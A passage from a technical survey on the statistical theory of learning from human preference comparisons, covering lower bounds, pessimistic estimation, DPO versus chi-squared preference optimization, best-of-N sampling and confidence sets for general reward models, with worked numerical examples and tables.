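The upper bound also has a factor of 1/γ that the lower bound lacks, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the allowed reward differences. Zhu and colleagues call pessimistic MLE optimal up to constant factors, but this treats the limits on features and weights as constants. With both limits at 1, as in the construction, 1/γ is about 9.5. If rewards can differ by as much as 6, it is about 405.

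The lower bound doesn't show whether that factor is necessary, because all its comparisons are nearly even. If the construction were changed so that response 3 lost to the others by about 6, each comparison would carry about a hundredth of the information. A gap ten times as large would then go undetected, so the unavoidable loss would be ten times as large. This loss grows in proportion to 1/√γ, which matches the worst case of the later analysis by Li and colleagues. Lopsided comparisons therefore make some additional loss unavoidable.

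The proof also doesn't cover the theorem's full range of n. The theorem states the bound for every n above a constant times dΛ², but the proof needs g to be less than 1/(6d) to keep the weight vector short. Since g = Λ√(d/(3n)), n must exceed 12d³Λ². For d = 30 and Λ = 10, that is about 32 million comparisons, while dΛ² is 3,000.

Part of this is easy to repair, because the weight vector still has length at most 1 when g is as large as 0.2/√d. Using that value lowers the requirement to about 8.3d²Λ² comparisons, or 750,000 in the example. For shorter logs, fixing g at its largest allowed value still gives a lower bound on the loss, but the bound no longer grows as n falls. A different construction might cover the whole stated range.

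### Logs sampled from a single model

Many preference logs contain pairs of answers from the base policy, the model that the company wants to improve. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues proved a lower bound for every method that learns only from such pairs. The learner's goal is a policy that balances reward against a KL penalty for leaving the base policy. Earlier lower bounds showed that a learner may need a huge number of samples before it sees its first good response. The new bound also limits how quickly the error can fall after that.

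The construction has one prompt and d responses. The target policies give all responses similar probabilities, but the base policy strongly favours one response and makes the others equally rare. Suppose there are ten responses and the base policy makes the favourite about 148 (e⁵) times as likely as each of the others. In 10,000 sampled pairs, about 8,900 pair the favourite with itself and provide no information. Each rare response is paired with the favourite only about 120 times.

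Let C be the coverage number that compares the target policy's feature covariance with the base policy's, taken at its worst over the allowed distance between the two policies. In this construction, C grows exponentially with that distance. Theorem 2.2 bounds two errors from below, up to constants:

- the sum of the absolute errors in the target policy's d weights is at least d√(C/n)
- the KL divergence from the target policy to the learned one is at least C/n or 1/d², whichever is smaller

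Without C, the first would be the ordinary rate for estimating d weights. √C has the same role as Λ in the bound for pessimistic MLE. The results depend on the measure of the allowed distance between the policies. The bounds above use the sum of the absolute differences in the policies' weights. Under other norms, the worst base policy has one very likely response and one very unlikely one. Only one weight then takes many comparisons to learn, and the rate no longer depends on the number of responses.

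Kim and colleagues compare a learner limited to the base policy's pairs with on-policy DPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, and the on-policy version draws each new batch of answers from the latest policy. After the first batch, that policy is closer to the target and covers it better, so the next batch is more informative. By their analysis, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C log(1/ε) comparisons with on-policy DPO and C/ε² with only the base policy's pairs. At ε = 0.01, these expressions equal about 4.6C and 10,000C.

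The logarithmic rate can't hold for arbitrarily small errors. Even with only two responses, a learner can't detect gaps much smaller than 1/√n from n noisy comparisons, however it chooses its pairs. Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons, so the figure of 4.6C is possible only if C is in the thousands. New samples still have the advantage that the 1/ε² isn't multiplied by C.

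The bound has more to do with the base policy's poor coverage than with the log being fixed. If another model produced the answers, that model's coverage replaces C.

### When the gaps stay fixed

The hardest problem in a worst-case bound changes as the log grows, because smaller gaps become detectable. A company has a single problem with fixed gaps, so once its log is long enough to detect them, mistakes become rare very quickly as the log grows further.

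Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, measured this with an algorithm called RL-LOW, for "locally optimal weights". It works as follows:

1. For each pair of responses that raters compared, compute the share of wins and convert it to log-odds, which estimates the reward gap. Clip extreme shares to the range that the assumed limit on rewards allows.
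2. For any two responses in a context, write their feature difference as a weighted sum of the feature differences in the log. Many weightings may work. Choose the one that minimises the sum of u²/N, where u is the weight on a compared pair and N is that pair's share of the log.
3. Add up the estimated gaps with those weights, and choose the response that is at least as good as every other.

Take the earlier log in which half the comparisons are blotting against bleach and half are bleach against baking soda. To compare blotting with soda, the algorithm adds the two gaps, each with a weight of 1. The minimised sum is 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4, the same as the squared coverage coefficient for that pair. The two quantities are always equal when λ is zero. The hardness of a problem is therefore

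H = the largest value of κ(s,a)² / gap(s,a)²

over all contexts s and all responses a other than the best, where κ(s,a) is the coefficient between a and the best response in s. A response is hard to rule out if the log connects it weakly to the best one or if it is almost as good.

For large enough n, RL-LOW's average loss is at most exp(−n/(C₁H)), where C₁ depends only on the limit on rewards. The matching lower bound applies when one response is at least four times harder to rule out than any other. For each such problem, there is a second one, of hardness between H and 8H, in which a different response is best. The losses of any method on the two problems add up to at least exp(−n/(C₂H)). Therefore, no method can achieve a bound that replaces H with a smaller power of H on all problems.

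The next table shows this for the wine example, with rewards of 2 for blotting and 0 for bleach. The losses are approximations for a learner that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward.

| Blotting's advantage over baking soda | H | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 10,000 | n = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.032 | 0.0001 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
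| Whichever is worst for that n | – | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

The first two rows eventually fall exponentially, while the last row halves each time n quadruples. The worst advantage is about 0.4 at n = 100 and about 0.02 at n = 40,000. A company that knew its answers differed by at least 0.1 could stop collecting data much sooner than the worst-case rate suggests, but it usually learns those gaps from the same log.

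RL-LOW subtracts no penalty, so it is a greedy method. It doesn't need a penalty because its theorems require the log to determine the reward difference between every two responses in every context. Chen and Tan prove that without this condition, there are always two problems such that no method's loss vanishes on both. The company's log doesn't satisfy the condition, because the two responses in a logged pair never differ in whether they mention a cleaner. A pessimistic learner still has a guarantee on this log against every policy that the log covers.

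Chen and Tan say they didn't analyse pessimistic MLE in this way because its bound fails with probability δ. To guarantee an exponentially small average loss, a learner would have to set δ according to H, which is unknown. This is a weakness of the bound rather than of the rule. With δ fixed, the penalty shrinks like 1/√n. Once it is well below the gaps, a pessimistic learner with a log like this one also makes mistakes with exponentially small probability.

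### Whether optimality favours pessimism

The lower bound for covered policies shows that pessimistic MLE has the best possible rate, but other methods could have the same rate. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examined this for logs of scores. They considered rules that pick the arm with the largest value of

r̂(a) + α/√N(a)

where r̂(a) is the mean score and N(a) the number of tries. A negative α gives the pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule and a positive α gives an optimistic rule. They fixed the number of tries of each arm and let the true rewards be anything between 0 and 1. Every method's worst-case loss is then at least of order 1/√N for the least-tried arm, and every rule whose α is within the usual confidence width achieves this up to a logarithmic factor. By this standard, pessimism has no advantage.

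Nothing in this class of problems connects how often an arm appears with how good it is. Suppose one arm has 10,000 tries and another has one, the noise has variance 1, and the confidence bounds use δ = 0.05. The pessimistic rule loses about 0.95 on average if the rare arm is worth 1 and the common one 0, and the optimistic rule loses the same amount if those values are swapped. The greedy rule never loses more than about 0.17 on average, so its worst-case average loss is the smallest of the three.

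Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which another minimax-optimal rule does better by a factor that grows without limit as the log grows. This is consistent with the matching bounds for RL-LOW, because those match only in the exponent, up to a constant. The factor in the proof grows like the exponential of √n, which is too slow to affect an exponent proportional to n.

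The main reply is that the class of problems is too broad. Zhu and colleagues restrict it to problems in which the log covers the best policy, and the rules perform differently under this restriction. In their four-response example, only the greedy learner keeps losing as the log grows. The best response there has a coefficient of about 1, so the example meets the restriction. In the reversed version, where pessimism loses 1.0, the best response has a coefficient of 100 at n = 10,000, so a limit such as Λ = 2 excludes that version.

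Xiao and colleagues offer two arguments for pessimism. The first compares what the upper bounds require. The pessimistic rule's bound is small if the log contains many tries of one good arm. The optimistic rule's bound requires many tries of every arm worse than some good arm, and the greedy rule's bound also requires many tries of that good arm. If five of ten arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one try each, the pessimistic rule has a smaller bound than the optimistic one with probability at least 1 − 1/252, or 99.6%. In simulations, the pessimistic rule beat the optimistic one on half of the two-armed problems and on a growing share as the number of arms rose. The optimistic rule still won when the log contained few tries of the best arms and many of all the others.

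The second argument divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's reward when the learner already knows which arm is best. Under this weighting, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a factor of √(log n), while the greedy and optimistic rules can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. But the weighting counts large losses less when the best arm has little data, which is where pessimism does badly. Xiao and colleagues therefore present the result as characterizing when pessimism helps.

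So minimax theory favours pessimism only if there is reason to think that the log covers a good policy. Nobody can confirm this from the log, because the best policy is unknown. The assumption is reasonable if a competent assistant wrote the answers, but with a poor assistant, raters may hardly ever have seen the best answers.

### Comparisons or ratings

A company that hasn't yet collected its log could ask raters to score each answer instead of comparing two. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the guarantees for the two kinds of data, using a pessimistic learner for both.

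An older model of ratings adds a fixed bias to each answer's true reward. This bias can give a worse answer the highest average rating, and more data cannot correct that. Ji and colleagues instead assume that the average rating increases with the true reward, so the best answer still has the highest average rating. In their main example, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average rating is the square of the reward. Such a rater scores poor answers even lower than they deserve, and the noise grows with the reward.

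Average ratings rank the answers in the same order as their rewards, but a small gap in ratings can correspond to a much larger gap in rewards. For example, rewards of 0.2 and 0 become average ratings of 0.04 and 0. If the learner's penalty for the best answer is 0.02, the lower-confidence-bound rule guarantees a loss of at most 0.04 in ratings, which can be a loss of 0.2 in true reward. When the penalty shrinks like 1/√n, the bound on the true loss shrinks only like the fourth root of 1/n, so halving it takes sixteen times as many ratings.

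Ji and colleagues find that comparisons have a better guarantee than ratings when the bias in ratings is extreme and raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model without bias. When they assume that comparisons are as biased and noisy as ratings, the provable advantage disappears. They cite experiments in which people chose fairly accurately among a few options, and they consider it reasonable to attribute the practical success of comparisons to lower bias and noise.

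## Penalising departure from the policy that produced the log

A confidence ellipsoid needs features that stay fixed while the learner estimates the weights. With 1,000 features, the matrix that defines the ellipsoid has a million entries, which is manageable. When preference training changes every weight of a language model, there are no fixed features, and a matrix with a row and a column for each of a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) describes measuring uncertainty efficiently as perhaps the greatest barrier to pessimism in language models.

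Developers usually penalise a policy's distance from a reference policy π₀ instead. π₀ is normally the model before preference training, and in the simplest setting it also produced both answers in every logged pair. The answers π₀ often gives are then common in the log, so a policy that stays close to π₀ mostly gives answers that raters have compared. To measure the distance, the learner needs only the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same text. If a different model wrote the logged answers, closeness to π₀ is weak evidence that the log covers the policy's answers.

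### The KL-regularised objective

The usual distance is the KL divergence, the average log ratio of the two policies' probabilities over the new policy's own answers:

KL(π‖π₀) = E over s∼ρ, a∼π of [ log( π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ) ]

The learner maximises the estimated reward minus β times this divergence, where β > 0 is the weight of the penalty:

E over s∼ρ, a∼π of [ r̂(s,a) ] − β KL(π‖π₀)

The best policy has a closed form:

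π\*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp( r̂(s,a)/β ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the sum of the numerators over all answers to the prompt. To check this, solve the formula for r̂ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes the average over prompts of β log Z(s), minus β KL(π‖π\*). Only the second part depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π\*.

Suppose π₀ answers the red-wine question with blotting 60% of the time, baking soda 30% and bleach 10%, and the estimated rewards are 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1, the best policy gives these answers 83%, 15% and 2% of the time. At β = 0.25, it recommends blotting 99% of the time.

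For free-form text, nobody can compute Z(s), because it sums over every possible answer. In the standard two-stage procedure, the learner fits a reward model r̂ and then improves the policy gradually with PPO, sampling answers from the current policy and scoring each with r̂ minus the penalty.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues avoided the second stage in 2023 by solving the closed form for the reward:

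r(s,a) = β log( π\*(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ) + β log Z(s)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward differences in the Bradley–Terry model. Any policy π therefore has an implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), and the learner can fit the policy directly to the raters' choices. Writing a⁺ for the preferred answer in a record and a⁻ for the other, the DPO loss is

− average over the log of log σ( β log[ π(a⁺|s)/π₀(a⁺|s) ] − β log[ π(a⁻|s)/π₀(a⁻|s) ] )

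The DPO loss is the loss for estimating rewards, with the implicit reward in place of ⟨θ, φ(s,a)⟩. Unlike PPO, DPO needs no samples from the new policy.

The weight β determines how far a preference moves the policy. If the estimated reward gap between blotting and bleach is 1, DPO multiplies the odds of choosing blotting over bleach by e^(1/β). That factor is 2.7 at β = 1. At β = 0.05, which Huang and colleagues consider a standard setting, it is about 485 million.

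### Answers that the DPO loss ignores

The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of logged answers. Suppose π₀ recommends blotting and bleach equally often and never mentions a cleaner. One policy recommends blotting 73% of the time and bleach 27%. Another recommends blotting 36.5% of the time, bleach 13.5% and a cleaner 50%. The ratio of blotting to bleach is the same, so the two policies have the same DPO loss. But the second policy's KL divergence from π₀ is infinite, because it recommends a cleaner and π₀ never does.

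Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a stronger version of this. They assume that the implicit rewards, as well as their differences, are nearly correct on average over π₀'s answers. If π₀ does not cover all possible answers, some policy meets this condition and still has an infinitely bad value of the KL-regularised objective. Their positive result for DPO requires global coverage, meaning that no policy gives any answer more than C times as often as π₀ does. The loss is then at most of order C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward. Language models rarely assign a text a probability of exactly zero, so C is finite in practice, but it can be enormous.

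The two-stage procedure needs less coverage because it measures the KL divergence on the new policy's own answers. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, the final policy's divergence from π₀ is at most 2R/β, so Song and colleagues require the log to cover only policies within that limit. They also propose HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it from fresh answers of the current policy. These answers need no labels, so the method still works with a fixed log. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the summaries of a 2.8-billion-parameter model in 50.5% of comparisons after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO. The model's KL divergence from π₀ was 49 after HyPO and 69 after DPO.

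### Why a small KL divergence is weak protection

Suppose a response has probability 0.001 under π₀ and 0.5 under the new policy. In a log of 1,000 pairs, it appears about twice. Its density ratio, the new probability divided by the old one, is 500, so it adds 0.5 × log 500, or about 3.1, to the KL divergence.

The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. Define the mean density ratio

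M(π) = E over s∼ρ, a∼π of [ π(a|s) / π₀(a|s) ]

The chi-squared divergence is M(π) − 1, and the same response adds 0.5 × 500 = 250 to it. (Huang and colleagues sometimes include a factor of one half, which only rescales β.) At β = 0.05, the KL penalty is about 0.16 and the chi-squared penalty about 12.5. If the response's estimated reward is 1 higher than the others', the change in policy raises estimated reward by 0.5, which is more than the KL penalty but less than the chi-squared penalty.

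The chi-squared charge has the advantage of matching the uncertainty. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward gaps on pairs drawn from π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in a policy's estimated advantage over π₀ is at most

ε √M(π)

So √M(π) has the same role as the linear coverage coefficient, and the learner can estimate it from the policies' probabilities without any features. In the example, √M(π) is about 16, so an error of 0.1 on typical logged pairs could become an error of 1.6 in the policy's value.

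Limiting the KL divergence doesn't usefully limit M(π). Song and colleagues calculate that a policy with divergence k can put probability p on an answer whose density ratio is as high as about exp(k/p). With k = 3.1, that is the ratio of 500 above when p = 0.5, and about 30 trillion when p = 0.1. They conjecture that, for this reason, a KL penalty can't give a useful guarantee under single-policy coverage.

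### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues turn the chi-squared penalty into a loss that, like DPO's, needs no reward model. For a penalty that averages a convex function f of the density ratio z over π₀'s answers, the reward is usually β f′(z) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The KL divergence has f(z) = z log z, which leads to DPO. The chi-squared divergence alone doesn't work, because its best policy can give some answers a probability of exactly zero, and the formula then fails for those answers. They therefore add the two:

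f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, so f′(z) = z + log z

Their method, χPO, is DPO with log z replaced by the link function h(z) = z + log z:

− average over the log of log σ( clip[ β h(π(a⁺|s)/π₀(a⁺|s)) − β h(π(a⁻|s)/π₀(a⁻|s)) ] )

The clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R, where rewards lie between 0 and R. For large z, the link grows like z, so a given reward gap requires a far smaller ratio than under KL alone. Under the combined penalty, no response's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1 + R/β, whereas under KL alone the factor can be as large as exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are 21 and 485 million. Under the combined penalty, the response with probability 0.001 would rise to only about 0.018, even if its estimated reward were 1 higher than all the others.

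### The guarantee

The argument is easiest to follow for a learner that fits a reward model and maximises estimated reward minus βM(π). Compare its choice π̂ with any policy π. The learner may underrate π by ε√M(π) and overrate its own choice by ε√M(π̂). Since π̂ has the higher penalised estimate, its loss in true reward is at most

ε√M(π) + βM(π) + [ ε√M(π̂) − βM(π̂) ]

The bracket is at most ε²/(4β) for any M(π̂), so the bound does not depend on the chosen policy's coverage. The best β for π is ε/(2√M(π)), which makes the total 2ε√M(π). Like the bound for pessimistic MLE, this is twice the estimation error times the comparator's coefficient. With a KL penalty, the bracket would be ε√M(π̂) − β KL(π̂‖π₀), which has no useful upper bound because M can grow exponentially with the divergence.

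χPO never fits a separate reward model, but Huang and colleagues prove that its policy maximises the penalised objective for its own implicit reward, so a similar argument applies. With probability at least 1 − δ and β tuned to the comparator π, the loss is at most of order

V e^(2R) √( M(π) log(|Π|/δ) / n )

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner considers and V limits the implicit reward gaps. This is a single-policy guarantee. It assumes that π₀ produced the logged answers, that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that Π contains the best policy under the combined penalty. The factor e^(2R) again reflects how little a lopsided comparison reveals. The best β depends on M(π), which is unknown for the optimal policy. Without that knowledge, a β proportional to ε still gives a bound for every comparator, but with M(π) in place of √M(π).

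### A problem that defeats DPO

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses:

| Response | Probability under π₀ | True reward | Misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | the rest, about 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The learner considers only these two reward functions. About 13.5% of logs contain neither response 1 nor response 2, however large n is. Both reward functions fit such a log equally well, so the learner may pick the misleading one. No method can be expected to compete with response 1 there, but response 0 appears in most pairs, so a good method should do about as well as always giving response 0.

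With n = 10,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives response 2 about 69% of the time and loses 0.34 relative to response 0. Raising β to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.011. But a large β hurts on other problems, because it keeps the policy close to π₀ even when the estimates are perfect. In a second problem, two responses are equally likely under π₀ and the learner knows their rewards exactly. The next table shows each method's loss on both problems, using the misleading estimate for the first and the worst possible reward gap for the second.

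| β | DPO, four responses | DPO, two responses | χPO, four responses | χPO, two responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.014 | 0.0004 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

At the same β, χPO is more conservative and loses more on the easy problem, but it can safely use a much smaller β. If each method uses the β that minimises the larger of its two losses, DPO loses about 0.023 and χPO about 0.003. With 100 million comparisons, the figures would be about 0.010 and 0.00003. DPO needs a β of at least about 1/(2 log n) to resist the misleading estimate, and this bound shrinks very slowly as n grows. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which DPO fails for every choice of β.

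In the four-response problem, DPO also lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers, as several teams have observed in practice. At β = 0.05, the probability of response 0 falls from 0.5 to 0.31 and that of response 3 falls almost to zero, while response 2, which no rater saw, gains the probability they lose. χPO raises the probability of response 0 to nearly 1. A drop in both the preferred and the rejected answers isn't always a bad sign. Song and colleagues show that when responses share features, a log of mediocre answers can be enough to identify a better one outside the log, and the policy has to take probability from the logged answers to give that one more.

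### Results on summaries

Huang and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to judge its summaries against a baseline. The table shows the win rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the log | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
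| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

DPO's performance collapses when the penalty is weak or training is long. χPO degrades much less, although it also gets worse after four passes at β = 0.05. Part of the gap comes from using the same β for both methods, since χPO's penalty is stricter at any given β. At their best settings, the two methods' results are statistically indistinguishable, with standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points in the first row. So the experiment supports using χPO to protect against a poor choice of β or too much training, but it gives little evidence that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO. It also covers only one small model and one task.

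### Faster rates when the KL term counts as part of performance

A separate line of work, mostly from 2025 and 2026, reports that offline learning under a KL penalty can be much faster than 1/√n. These results measure performance differently. They score a policy by its true reward minus β times its KL divergence, and compare it with the policy π\* that maximises this score, the closed form above with the true reward in place of r̂. A learned policy π̂ then loses exactly

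β KL(π̂‖π\*)

For small errors in the estimated reward, this loss is proportional to the square of the error. Suppose two responses are equally likely under π₀ and have the same true reward, but the learner overrates one by 0.01. At β = 0.05, it gives that response 55% of the time, and the loss is 0.00025. Since the estimation error shrinks like 1/√n, the loss shrinks like 1/n.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove this rate under single-policy coverage in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. Up to logarithmic factors and the size of the reward class, their learner needs on the order of C/(βε) records for a loss of ε, compared with C/ε² for an unregularised learner, where C measures how well π₀ covers π\*. Their main analysis uses logs of scores, and an appendix extends it to comparisons fitted by maximum likelihood, with a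 matching lower bound for small ε.

The learner in this proof uses explicit pessimism in addition to the KL penalty. It subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimated reward before putting the result into the closed form. The loss is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error under some policy between π̂ and π\*, and the log might cover that intermediate policy badly. But if no penalised estimate exceeds the true reward, the mean squared error under the intermediate policy is at most the one under π\*, so the log only has to cover π\* well. This is because moving towards the true rewards shifts probability to the answers that the learner underrated most. For comparisons, the condition only has to hold after adding some constant to all the estimates for a prompt, which doesn't change the policy.

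*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same dependence on ε from comparisons without subtracting an uncertainty penalty. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, every possible π\* gives each answer between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times as often as π₀ does, so π₀ covers all the candidates to some degree. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) lists an additional factor of e^(1/β) in the bound for this approach. This factor is only about 2.7 at β = 1 but about 485 million at β = 0.05, so greedy learning has a useful guarantee here only when the KL penalty is strong.

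### How the two sets of results fit together

Measured by true reward alone, a policy trained with a fixed β keeps losing something even with unlimited data. For any comparator π,

loss in true reward ≤ loss in the KL-regularised score + β KL(π‖π₀)

The fast rates apply only to the first term. The second shrinks only if β does, and a smaller β slows the first. Ji and colleagues calculate the whole trade-off for logs of scores with S contexts and A responses. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable loss in the regularised score is SAC/(βn) when β is at least √(SAC/n), and √(SAC/n) when β is smaller. With 100 contexts, two responses, C = 2 and a million records, the switch comes at β = 0.02:

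| β | Loss in the regularised score | Penalty term for a comparator at KL divergence 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.104 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

The table holds C fixed to keep the example simple, but C usually rises as β falls, because π\* moves further from π₀. In the four-response problem at β = 0.05 and n = 10,000, π\* gives the rare response 1 about 69% of the time, nearly 14,000 times as often as π₀. The fast-rate bound is then too large to be informative, so DPO's failure there does not contradict it.

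If the score includes a chi-squared penalty instead, Zhao and colleagues prove a 1/n rate for a greedy learner with no condition on coverage, and their simulations are consistent with this. The best policy under this score is close to π₀, so the learner only has to match a policy that the log covers well. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that the first analysis of offline comparisons with the forward KL divergence, which averages the log ratio over π₀'s answers, reached only the 1/√n rate.

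The right score depends on the purpose of the penalty. Kim and colleagues prefer to treat π\* as the target, because a model can have high reward and still behave undesirably, for example by collapsing to a few answers. If the company values the variety and style of its present assistant, the KL term measures something it wants. If the penalty is only a safeguard against bad estimates, true reward is the right measure, and the fast rates don't show that the safeguard works.

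### Pessimism at sampling time

A company can also leave the model unchanged and use the reward estimates only when answering a prompt. In best-of-N sampling, it draws N answers from π₀ and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. This raises no answer's probability by more than a factor of N, so it limits the harm from a misleading estimate only when N is small. In the four-response problem with n = 10,000 and the misleading estimate, the loss relative to response 0 is about 0.0007 for N = 10, 0.20 for N = 10,000 and 0.50 for N = 100,000.

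Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N can be optimal for a well-chosen N under strict coverage conditions, but that it degrades when N is too large. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses rejection sampling to apply a chi-squared penalty at inference time, and they prove that drawing more samples doesn't make it worse.

The method rests on a simple formula. With a penalty of (β/2)M(π), the best policy for a prompt has density ratio

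π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) = the larger of 0 and ( r̂(s,a) − λ(s) )/β

where λ(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To sample from this policy, draw an answer from π₀ and accept it with a probability proportional to its ratio, repeating until one is accepted. In the four-response problem at β = 0.01, the largest ratio is 52, so an accepted answer takes about 52 draws on average. The policy gives response 2 only 0.26% of the time and loses about 0.001. Extra draws make it more likely that the procedure finds an acceptable answer in time, but the policy it samples from stays the same.

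## Pessimism with neural networks and other general reward models

The chi-squared penalty depends on density ratios, so it can penalise a policy heavily just for rewording advice that π₀ already gives. A confidence set of reward functions can avoid this, because any sensible reward model scores the two wordings about equally. But the ellipsoid from pessimistic MLE doesn't work for a neural network.

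### Why the ellipsoid fails

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to rewards that are nonlinear in the weights θ. They assume that no reward exceeds α₀ in size, that its gradient in θ is never longer than α₁, and that its matrix of second derivatives never exceeds α₂. Their Theorem A.2 then bounds the error ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖\_{Σ+λI} by

C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B) B² )

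For linear rewards, α₂ is zero and the bound reduces to the earlier lemma. Otherwise, the terms in α₂ don't vanish as n grows. With α₀, α₁ and B all equal to 1 and α₂ only 0.1, the bound never falls below 1.03C. Lowering that floor to 0.1C would require α₂ to be about 0.001, which would make the reward almost linear. Unlike in the linear case, Σ contains gradients at the true weights. The learner doesn't know these weights, so it can't construct the ellipsoid.

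Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a better bound exists. Without further assumptions, no bound on the error in the weights can shrink to zero, because different weights can define the same reward function. For example, take a network with one input x and reward w₁ tanh(w₂x). The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give identical rewards, so even with unlimited data the estimate can be one when the truth is the other. An ellipsoid that contains both also contains their midpoint, (0, 0), where every reward is zero, even though that reward function may be inconsistent with the log.

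### Keeping every reward function that fits

Zhan and colleagues avoid the problem by putting reward functions in the confidence set instead of weights. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, handles whole trajectories, and a single response is a trajectory of one step. Let ℓ(r) be the average negative log-likelihood of the raters' choices under the reward function r. For single responses, the algorithm works as follows:

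1. Find the reward function r̂ in the class with the smallest loss.
2. Keep every r in the class with n(ℓ(r) − ℓ(r̂)) ≤ ζ, where ζ is the slack.
3. For each policy π, find the smallest value of E[r(s,a) − r(s,b)] over the functions kept, where a comes from π and b from the baseline policy.
4. Return the policy for which this smallest value is largest.

With a slack of ζ = 3, the set contains every reward function that makes the recorded choices at least e⁻³, or 5%, as probable as r̂ does. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 raters preferred blotting to bleach, and the estimated reward gap was 0.99. The set then contains every gap from 0.46 to 1.57. This range extends slightly further above the estimate than below it because large gaps are harder to tell apart. If all 100 raters had preferred blotting, the set would contain every gap above about 3.5, up to any limit the class imposes, and a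 pessimistic learner would assign blotting an advantage of about 3.5. Building the set does not require Σ or γ.

The set also leads the learner to the right choice in the four-response problem where one misleading comparison makes the greedy learner choose wrongly. At n = 10,000, that comparison can change the log-likelihood by only about 1.4 over the allowed values of the first weight, so with ζ = 3 the learner can't rule out any of them. Relative to response 3, the lower bounds of responses 1, 2 and 4 are about −1.4, −1.5 and 0.05, so the learner picks response 4, the best one.

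### The guarantee

Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model (or another known increasing function of the reward gap), that the true reward function is in the class and that all rewards lie between 0 and R. If the slack is a suitable multiple of log(𝒩/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss against any comparator π is at most

c · (C(π)/γ) · √( log(𝒩/δ) / n )

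Here c is a universal constant, C(π) is the coverage coefficient for general reward classes, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over gaps from −R to R. The bracketing number of the reward class, 𝒩, replaces the number of features d.

The bracketing number 𝒩 counts the reward functions that the learner could tell apart by their predictions. A bracket sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each choice, for every possible pair of responses. For any pair, the gaps between the limits, summed over the two choices, can total at most 1/n. 𝒩 is the smallest number of brackets needed for the predictions of each function in the class to lie within a single bracket.

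With one prompt, two answers and reward gaps between −3 and 3, the win probability lies between 0.047 and 0.953. For n = 100, each bracket is 0.005 wide, so the bracketing number 𝒩 is about 181 and its logarithm is 5.2. With a hundred such prompts, no shared features and n = 10,000, 𝒩 is about 18,100 to the power of 100, but its logarithm is only 980. The bound depends on the logarithm, so a learner can use a very large class.

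A neural network can still be too large for the theorem to give a useful bound. A billion 16-bit weights have at most 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so log 𝒩 is at most about 11 billion. With this estimate, the bound is useful only if the log has well over 11 billion comparisons or coverage is exceptionally good. The true bracketing number may be far smaller, since many settings produce nearly the same predictions, but it is hard to calculate.

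### Why the proof avoids the weights

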